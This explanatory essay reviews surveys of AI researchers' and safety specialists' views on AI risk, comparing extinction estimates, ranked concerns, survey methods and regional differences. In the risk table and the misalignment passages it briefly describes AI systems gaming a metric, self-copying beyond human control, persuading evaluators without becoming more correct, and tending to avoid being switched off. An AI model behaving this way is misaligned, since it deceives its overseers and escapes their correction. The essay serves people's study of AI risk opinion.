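# What AI researchers and developers outside the English-speaking safety community believe about AI risk

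## Whose opinions on AI risk have been counted, and how?

AI risk covers the harms that AI may cause, from phone scams using cloned voices to human extinction. People who work on AI disagree about which harms deserve attention first and how likely the worst ones are. Most of the expert opinion that newspapers quote on AI risk comes from surveys that American and British groups designed and ran in English. Researchers and developers in China, Russia, continental Europe, Africa, South Asia and Latin America have also answered polls, but fewer people quote the results.

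### Practitioner polls and the people who cite them

A practitioner poll surveys people who research AI systems, build them or apply them in their jobs. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) lists two other groups that are polled about AI, the general public and elites such as chief executives and policymakers. Pollsters ask practitioners because they know the systems first-hand, and because many of the risks have no past cases to count.

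The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which rules that come too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Surveys can supply some of the missing evidence. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* that US government strategy documents on AI often cite survey results, and that surveys have also influenced British policy and the plans of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They were looking at surveys of the public, but officials have the same reasons to quote experts. Journalists also like a single number. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who ran University College London's survey of AI researchers, complain in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that some polls of the field drew wide coverage despite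 poor design or small samples.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hundreds of researchers and company heads signed it. The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, had the polling firm YouGov put the same words to 1,001 US voters that July, and 70% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed when a student association put the statement to them in 2024. The polls show what share of respondents agreed, but the list of signatures doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

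Even a good poll of practitioners measures only what they believe, which may be a poor guide to what will happen. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the 272 experts on their panel specialize in AI risk but have no track record in forecasting, and that research on long-range forecasts suggests specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

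### Four groups, two comparisons

The safety community is the largely English-speaking network of researchers and organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces its ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about highly capable AI as a threat to human survival, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the worry into a list of technical problems. Much of the community's moral outlook came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold the network together. It also distinguishes the safety community from "AI ethics", a loose set of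 scholars and activists who emphasise the harms AI systems already do.

Most AI researchers in English-speaking countries do not work on safety, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some idea of how their views differ from those of safety researchers. Field asked 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning, most of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" scored 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. The claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI scored 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71 among the same groups, in that order. The groups were closer on whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and all leaned towards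 yes. I would not put weight on the decimals, since there were at most about ten safety researchers, mainly from the Cambridge fellowship Field belonged to.

The third group, AI researchers elsewhere, is very mixed. A Russian software developer and a Kenyan academic may have little in common except that neither works in an English-speaking country's AI industry. The fourth group is the general public of each country. Practitioners may differ from the public in their own country as much as they differ from colleagues abroad.

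"Outside the English-speaking safety community" can mean outside the English-speaking world or outside the professional circle of safety researchers. A machine-learning engineer in Manchester works in the English-speaking world but not in AI safety, and the reverse is true of a researcher at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. If a poll of engineers in Shenzhen found less fear of rogue AI than a poll of safety researchers in London, the difference might be due to nationality or profession, and which one couldn't be determined from these two polls alone. A comparison between countries has to use people in the same profession, such as engineers in both places.

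AI professionals' views also differ by where they work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is based on 25 long interviews, reports that staff at the leading AI companies regularly discuss AI that improves itself, while academics were systematically sceptical of the idea. A country's researchers may therefore appear less worried about AI risk simply because most of those surveyed work in universities.

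The groups also overlap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a Chinese-led report with three co-leads: Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh and two other contributors to the report, Malcolm Murray and Tom David, also co-wrote the study by Saeri and colleagues. At least some of the apparent agreement between international expert documents comes from the same people having worked on both.

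### The risks that respondents rank

Questionnaires usually offer some version of the following six risks. The examples are invented, and the last is the most speculative.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People use a working AI system for bad ends, such as cyberattack, fraud or propaganda | A fraudster clones a grandson's voice and phones to ask for money |
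| Conflict between states | Governments build AI into weapons, or race each other and cut corners | An army buys drones that pick their own targets because its neighbour has them |
| Unreliable systems | The system makes mistakes | A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine |
| Social harms | Widespread use damages jobs, fairness, privacy or independence, even if each system works | A translator loses regular clients to a cheap app |
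| Misalignment | The system pursues an aim that its makers or users did not intend | A help-desk bot that earns credit for closing complaints closes them unsolved |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer correct or stop the system | A firm cancels a trading program that has already copied itself to other servers |

Misalignment is the hardest of these to tell from an ordinary fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that helps show the difference. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An unreliable agent might have got lost, but this one could still navigate well. It had learned to reach a place, when its makers wanted it to fetch a coin. In another experiment, human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that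 their answers were right, without making the answers more correct.

A misaligned system can remain under human control. How dangerous it is depends on what it can do and where people deploy it, including whether it is connected to a power grid or a bank, what it can reach over the internet, and which actions it has permission to take. The coin-seeking agent, for example, is misaligned but threatens nobody. This is part of why a respondent can think misalignment is common and still rate loss of control as a remote possibility.

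Existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and comparably severe loss of human power, doesn't belong in the table because it describes how bad an outcome is, not what causes it. A pathogen that terrorists design with AI could in principle cause such an outcome, and so could an AI system that nobody can switch off. A respondent who fears extinction may therefore be worried about misuse.

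Designers also categorize AI risks differently, which greatly affects rankings. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue that sorts risks from earlier lists into seven domains and 24 subdomains, puts weapons under malicious actors but competition between developers or states under socioeconomic and environmental harm, so "conflict between states" has no single category. The *International AI Safety Report* groups unreliability and loss of control together as malfunctions. The World Internet Conference uses five groups, places loss of control among the catastrophic and existential risks, and excludes military uses as beyond its scope. Anyone ranking those five groups could not put war first, however much they feared it. Some threats fit two categories under any scheme. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons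 and dangerous capabilities.

### Four ways of asking

In the largest polls, researchers email questionnaires to people who have published scientific papers. These polls can show how opinion varies among published researchers in many countries at once, but they miss engineers who never publish. Field's survey was a small poll of this type, and most of its email addresses came from authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

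Workforce and student polls survey the employees of a firm, the members of a profession or the students at a university. They can reach people who build AI but don't write papers about it, or who will build it in a few years. The results show the opinion of the group polled, so the Harvard result above is weak evidence about students in general, and even weaker evidence about those who go on to work in AI.

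Long interviews with a few participants can show why people hold a view and how they interpret a question, but 25 interviews cannot establish what share of a profession holds that view. (A training programme for AI safety researchers funded the interview study above, which is relevant to its findings on attitudes to safety.) Interviews can also supply the wording for a later questionnaire. Field took the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts conducted by another researcher, Vael Gates, and turned the nine most important into survey statements.

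Expert panels are more structured. Some are foresight exercises, in which selected experts discuss possible futures. Others use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi panel in 2025, with funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In September, the experts rated the risks and could give written reasons. In October, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymised reasons, and could revise their answers. They repeated this in November. The anonymity keeps well-known experts from swaying the others, and the repeated rounds clear up disagreements that come only from misreading a definition. A panel can show where informed people still differ after considering each other's views, but not what the profession at large thinks, because the organisers choose who qualifies and the experts choose whether to join. The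 Saeri panel had members from 37 countries, but 79% of them came from Europe or North America.

### Some survey vocabulary

A sampling frame is the list from which pollsters pick the people they will invite. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023) treats the coverage of that list as one of the most important things to check about a survey, since people missing from it have no chance to answer. Pollsters can sample voters from an electoral register, but AI researchers have no such register, so pollsters compile a list from conference proceedings or online paper archives. If the archive holds only papers in English, the list leaves out researchers who publish only in Chinese or Russian.

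A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach, such as those on a mailing list, in a lecture hall or following a social media account. Even a large one can mislead. Statisticians can calculate how far the result from a random sample is likely to be from the truth about the whole group, if the sampling frame is good, but a convenience sample gives them no basis for doing so. An AAPOR (2013) task force on samples of this general kind paid special attention to the difficulty of drawing inferences from them.

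The response rate is roughly the share of invited people who answer. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard from about 10%. Saeri and colleagues could trace 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those experts, or 20%, completed the survey. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2016) cautions that the rate alone does not show whether a survey has error, or how much. Results are skewed when the people who answer think differently from those who don't, which pollsters call non-response bias. An email about AI catastrophe may well appeal most to people who already worry about it, or to those who are tired of hearing about it.

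A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of the question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives examples from American politics. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of respondents chose the economy from a list as the issue that had mattered most to their vote, but only 35% named it when answering in their own words. In January 2003, 68% favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

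Something similar may happen in AI polls. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns, and twentieth when only those with relevant knowledge scored each risk's severity. The gap isn't purely a framing effect, because not all the experts scored each risk. Still, a newspaper could have reported either ranking as what the experts think.

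People also adjust their survey answers towards what seems safe or socially approved. Pew Research Center notes that Americans understate their drug use and overstate their churchgoing, especially when an interviewer is present. An engineer whose employer or government has taken a public position on AI could have similar reasons to answer cautiously, and this pressure may differ between countries.

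Survey questions written in one culture may also not work well in another. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that reported public surveys about AI and concluded that such surveys are prone to building in Western assumptions about ethics and social values. Only six of the papers had an author from the Global South, and eleven had no author from the country where the study took place.

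## What have surveys run from the United States and Britain found?

The two largest polls of AI researchers seem to conflict on how much the profession fears a catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, polled 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the median answer to its main question about human extinction was a 5% chance. University College London (UCL) polled 4,260 in the summer of 2024, and only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Researchers in many countries answered both polls, so the results describe people who publish on AI worldwide.

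### AI Impacts, October 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) tried to reach people with no special interest in AI risk. They looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found 18,459 working addresses. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% responded. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two major funders of AI safety work, funded the survey.

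Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The basic version, which 1,321 people answered, asked "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the mean as 16.2%, much higher than the median because some respondents gave very large numbers. The version that added "within the next 100 years" also had a median of 5%.

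The remaining version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median was 10%. This was higher than the 5% median for the basic wording, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be likelier than all of them together. The difference comes mostly from people's preference for round numbers. Under the loss-of-control wording, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and under the basic wording 47% did, so a few people choosing 10% instead of 5% can double the median. The widely quoted 5% could easily have been 10% without much change in what researchers believed.

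In a different type of question, nearly everyone also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey calls this high-level machine intelligence. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these respondents still gave the worst outcome at least 5%. The median for the worst outcome was also 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 polls. The median for the best outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in this survey.

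The survey by Grace and colleagues, which people cite as evidence that researchers fear extinction, also found more concern about misuse than about misalignment. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion, and 73% both for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations and for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses. In the ranking by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh, and powerful systems with the wrong goals reducing the human role in decisions came tenth.

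However, when the survey described misalignment as the worry that an advanced AI system will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Of the 671 people asked about other people's worries, 55% thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of the public rather than their colleagues.

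Katja Grace, who leads the project, ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, when the 2023 results appeared in a journal, she promised the 2024 results "soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They do not seem to have come out by December 2026, so the newest published answers are best read as what researchers believed in the autumn of 2023.

### University College London, summer 2024

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader group. They invited 99,516 people, picked at random from those who had written papers posted since 2020 in the AI sections of arXiv, an online archive. This group includes people who build AI systems, scientists who use AI tools in other fields, and social scientists who study AI. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents received no payment. Of those who replied, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

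The UCL team gives its response rate as 7.6%, but AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both are correct, because the UCL team counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while AI Impacts counts only the 4,260 people whose answers the team used. AI Impacts' 15% response rate for its own survey includes anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison. That is about half the AI Impacts rate, and the UCL team accepts that some self-selection is likely.

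They asked about harm in two ways. In the closed question, respondents picked from a list of negative effects AI could have "on people's lives", taken from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers ranked reduced social interaction fourth, while the public ranked worse customer service fourth. Because the list was written for the general public and asked about effects on people's lives, the answers were unlikely to show much about respondents' views on extinction.

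The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use, which includes crime and other deliberate harm, came first with 10.6%. Misuse, which means incorrect or inappropriate use, came second with 9.9%, followed by misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%) each came up less often than hype (5.1%).

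The 3% depends partly on how finely the team divided the categories. "Disempowerment", "advanced AI" and unspecified fears about safety were each counted separately. Adding them to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is more than malicious use alone, but nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one of the categories about bad or careless use. Whether we merge both sets of categories or neither, worries about what people do with AI were more common than worries about runaway AI.

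Respondents' main concerns also varied with their views on AGI, a term the survey left undefined. 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main concern for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. People who think AGI may never exist have less reason to worry about it, but that can't fully explain the low numbers, because about 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named a different main concern. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

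### Smaller polls of researchers and experts

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put AI Impacts' five-outcome question to authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 people they invited took part. The median probability given to "extremely bad" was 2%, less than half the median AI Impacts found among similar researchers in 2016 and 2022. It's hard to see why researchers would have become less worried and then more worried again, so a difference of a few points between two polls probably doesn't mean much.

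Some polls don't use probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Even a small probability can make something plausible, so a person who would have answered "2%" to AI Impacts could have agreed or disagreed.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in 2025 that received 475 responses. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up the AI methods of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. People who expected current methods to stall had less reason to see loss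 of control as urgent.

Between August and October 2024, Pew Research Center polled 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. They were more optimistic about AI than the American public, though both groups wanted more regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, in which Luye Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high, while 21% fell into the positive group and 9.5% were sceptics. This fits the AI Impacts finding that many optimists don't rule out an extremely bad outcome.

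Field's poll of 111 experts suggests one reason they disagree. Their answers formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool that people can control and another that saw it as an agent that they may be unable to control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because the arguments persuade people who encounter them, but it is just as possible that only people who are already worried look for the arguments.

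### What the safety community answers

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation in California, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same loss was to result from AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

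These figures don't show that the safety community is four to six times as worried as AI Impacts' respondents, whose figure was 5%, because the questions differ. Bensinger asked about a broader outcome than extinction or disempowerment, since a comfortable future in which humanity achieves a small fraction of what it could have could also count. People who think the future could be enormously good have more to lose on this definition. But Bensinger asked about a narrower set of causes. A war fought with AI weapons that work as intended would count towards AI Impacts' basic question but not towards Bensinger's question about systems that ignore their deployers' intentions.

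In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk and 3% among AI specialists. Because the existential-risk group was so small, its plausible range runs from 1.9% to 14%. The median among 88 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in predicting events, was 0.38%. If the existential-risk specialists were at all typical of the safety community, the broader outcome in Bensinger's poll must account for part of its 20% and 30% figures.

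People who choose a career in AI safety have usually concluded that the risk is large, and audiences for talks on the subject are self-selected in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a poll of people who had come to a Harvard event to hear about existential risk, using a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' basic question. Before the talks, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. Self-selection probably explains much of this result. The organisers had also added a note about AI development continuing "unimpeded" and offered bands instead of a blank box for the answer, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two polls.

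### Should anyone ask researchers for a probability?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined AI Impacts' invitation to take its 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect an AI catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Other critics quoted in the article objected that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

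O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object more generally that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, when knowing how to build a system doesn't tell you how it will affect the world. They also argue that forecasts hide the uncertainty and range of opinion in the field, and leave no room for respondents to describe the risk in their own terms. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the same team's Responsible AI UK article, describes researchers' answers as valuable for their insight into "current risk perceptions" and doesn't claim that they predict the future.

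People are also bad at expressing very small chances. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers behave the same way, some of those who answered 5% might have given a tiny number if asked this way.

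Grace answers most of this criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ, and convincingly rebuts the charge that worried people inflated the result. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit when it mentioned extinction. Only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought about these effects only a little or very little also gave a median of 5%. Grace adds that much of the money raised for the survey was for paying respondents, which would make little sense if the aim were a biased sample.

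Dietterich's point about assuming high-level machine intelligence applies to the five-outcome question. The three direct questions about extinction don't include that assumption, and their median answers were still 5% or 10%, so the worry persists without it. It's harder to test whether asking about extinction raises the estimates. Half the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction, but all of them had to estimate the probability of something they might never have brought up themselves.

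Grace argues that a person who meant one in a million but felt they had to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many people also wrote 10% or more, and it's hard to believe that they all meant a tiny probability. As far as Grace knows, the lightning effect has appeared in only one study, and it isn't obvious that the answers it produces are better. These points make it unlikely that the 5% really means one in a million, but they don't show that respondents would defend 5% against 1%.

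Grace doesn't claim that researchers forecast well, and their answers give good reason to doubt it. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A different random group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, put the 50% date at 2116, though the two achievements are nearly the same. Grace still thinks the forecasts are worth having, because they show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny, and because governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes it down.

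Grace has the stronger argument about who answered the survey, but the critics are right that a 5% median is poor evidence that the chance of a catastrophe is anywhere near 5%. The median is still good evidence that most published AI researchers would not rule one out.

### How 5% and 3% can both be true

AI Impacts' 5% is a median probability, while UCL's 3% is a share of people. Suppose 100 researchers each see a 5% chance that AI will end humanity and a 95% chance that deepfakes will corrupt elections. Their median probability of extinction is 5%, but when asked what worries them most, all of them may name deepfakes and none extinction. If instead three researchers are certain of extinction and the other 97 think it impossible, the median probability is zero, but 3% would name extinction as their main worry.

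Respondents to the AI Impacts survey typically gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance, yet more of them were extremely concerned about deepfakes than about a catastrophe from badly set AI goals. Grace also says in the FAQ that AI researchers often seem to express more concern about other issues than about extinction. The Responsible AI UK article's headline that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat therefore goes too far. UCL asked for only one worry, so researchers who named something else may also worry about extinction.

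Many in the safety community would find it strange to believe in a 5% chance of human extinction and worry more about fake videos. If the number is meant literally, the expected loss of life is far greater than anything deepfakes are likely to cause. Some researchers may use 5% loosely to mean that they can't rule extinction out. Others may believe the number but worry more about harms they can already see or think they can do something about. The results don't distinguish these groups, because neither survey included a question about how respondents' probabilities and worries fit together.

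### How wide is the gap?

The table compares the probability polls. The outcomes differ, so the rows only roughly form a scale.

| Who answered | Fieldwork | What they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 524 machine-learning authors (Zhang and colleagues) | 2019 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2% |
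| 15 existential-risk specialists (Karger and colleagues) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 1,321 AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 44 people working on long-term AI issues (Bensinger) | 2021 | Much less valuable future, through too little safety research | 20% |
| The same 44 people | 2021 | Much less valuable future, through AI not doing what deployers intended | 30% |

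Opinion may have moved since these polls. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. A petition can't show what share of staff agree, but this one comes from a group that the big surveys reached poorly. In AI Impacts' sample, people from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

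In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower one. The two questions are too different to measure a trend, but the higher recent figure is consistent with growing concern.

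In published surveys, people who work on AI safety give risk estimates four to six times as high as those of AI researchers in general, though some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The two groups may differ even more in their priorities. The safety community exists because its members put catastrophe first, while about 7% of respondents to the UCL survey named existential risk, alignment or control as their main worry. So if a poll of engineers in Moscow or Shenzhen found a median risk estimate of 5%, and hardly any of them named extinction as their main worry, they would differ sharply from the safety community but not from AI researchers in general.

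## Do researchers from different regions answer the same questionnaire differently?

Researchers who went to university in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than those who went to university in North America. AI Impacts found this in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers from different regions gave much closer answers on whether the long-run result would be good or bad.

These comparisons avoid the main difficulty of setting a Chinese poll against an American one, because everyone answered the same questions at the same time. But the respondents from every region publish at the same few conferences. The papers also don't break down by region which threats researchers put first, though those would be the most useful regional answers.

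### Place of study and place of work

The two big surveys define region differently. AI Impacts grouped people by where they took their undergraduate degree, while UCL asked which country they work in. Someone who studied in Beijing and now works in Boston counts as Asian in AI Impacts' results and as American in UCL's.

AI researchers often move between regions. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues) describes them as coming from, and being in demand, all over the world. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the first paper in the AI Impacts series, reports that many of its Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia. The survey used undergraduate university as a proxy for country of origin, so "Asian" in AI Impacts' results means a person with a first degree from an Asian university, whatever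 their citizenship or current address.

### The 44-year gap of 2016

The 2016 survey went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied in May and June. Its funders included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which also works on risks from AI. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Asian respondents' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for the North Americans. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

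To check whether something other than region could explain the gap, Grace and colleagues fitted a statistical model that held gender, seniority, citations and question format constant. The model predicts the logarithm of each person's waiting time. The coefficient for North America relative to Asia was 1.05, so North Americans expected to wait about e^1.05, or 2.9, times as long as Asians. Europeans expected to wait about 1.7 times as long as Asians. Seniority and citations made no detectable difference.

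The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. At most 259 people answered this question, and if they were a typical mix of the respondents, only about 80 were Asian and 65 North American. The survey also asked some people when machines could take over particular jobs, and the regional pattern in those answers is less consistent. The table gives the median number of years from 2016.

| Job that machines could fully take over | Asia | Europe | North America |
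|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| Every occupation | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Researchers from Asia gave earlier dates than those from North America in every row, but the difference for truck drivers was only about five months. Researchers from Europe gave the earliest date for AI researchers and the latest for surgeons. The median date from Asia for machines taking over every occupation was five years earlier than the one for AI research, even though AI research is one of those occupations.

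The wording of the question affected the answers more than the respondents' region did. Asian respondents expected AI to be able to do "every task" in 30 years but "every occupation" in 104 years, a gap of 74 years between two nearly identical achievements. Asian and North American respondents differed by 44 years on the "every task" question.

### Dates in 2023

By October 2023 the regional gap had shrunk. Grace and colleagues found that Asian respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Respondents to this question included 624 Asians, 499 Europeans, 414 North Americans and 72 people from other regions.

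The 2016 and 2023 gaps compare different groups, so the three-quarters drop between them can't be read as an equal drop in disagreement. The 2016 figure compares Asians with North Americans, while the 2023 figure compares Asians with all other respondents, including Europeans, who had been closer to the Asian view in 2016. The combined forecast also fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023, which made a gap of 44 years less likely.

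The eleven-year difference between regions is smaller than the effect of the question's format in the same survey. Half the respondents named a year for a given probability, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. The other half named a probability for a given year, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. The regional difference is also smaller than the 13 years by which the whole sample's forecast had moved since the previous survey, in the summer of 2022. Region does still seem to affect the dates people give, since the difference between Asians and North Americans was statistically significant in all three surveys.

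### Good and bad outcomes

A person who predicts an early date may or may not welcome it. AI Impacts published the median answers by region for its 2023 question about five long-run outcomes.

| First degree from | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
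| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

Asian respondents were slightly more optimistic, giving less probability to an "on balance bad" outcome but the same 5% as everyone else to the worst one. Grace and colleagues tested whether respondents' backgrounds were associated with their answers on dates and outcomes, and they report a regional link only for dates.

The direct questions about human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, gave a different result. The median answer was 10% among Asians and 5% among both Europeans and North Americans. As with the survey's overall medians, this doubling may reflect only a slight difference in answers. Grace and colleagues don't say which of their three wordings the regional medians come from, or whether they combined them. Answers varied about as much with how much people had thought about the subject. The median was 9% among those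 who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had thought about it little.

Still, Asian respondents in this sample typically rated extinction at least as likely as European and North American respondents did. Neither result fits the idea that extinction is a peculiarly Western worry, though a probability doesn't show where a risk ranks among a person's concerns.

The survey asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, which gives some evidence of how respondents rank risks. The article doesn't break these answers down by region, so it doesn't show whether Asian researchers put misuse further ahead of misalignment than Americans do. The anonymised data are public, and somebody could probably produce the breakdown if the file records where respondents studied.

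### Who replied

A comparison between regions can also mislead if researchers in one region are less likely to reply than those in another. In 2016, respondents and non-respondents had a similar regional mix. In 2023, AI Impacts used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. It found that people in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invited researcher, which implies a response rate of roughly 13%, against 15% overall. "People in Asia" could mean those who lived there or those who had studied there.

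The lower response rate among Asian researchers hardly affects the overall forecast. They made up about 39% of the respondents from known regions who answered the question on dates. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share of the field was about 46%. Counting them at that share would bring the combined forecast forward by less than a year. It would be more serious if the Asian researchers who replied thought differently from those who didn't, which we can't tell from the response rate.

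The reward for taking part also varied by country. AI Impacts chose to pay $50 after a trial in which people offered money replied at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing. But the payment service refused to pay some participants, and AI Impacts warned in its invitation that people in some countries could only have the money donated to charity. Researchers in those countries, which aren't listed in the article, had less reason to reply.

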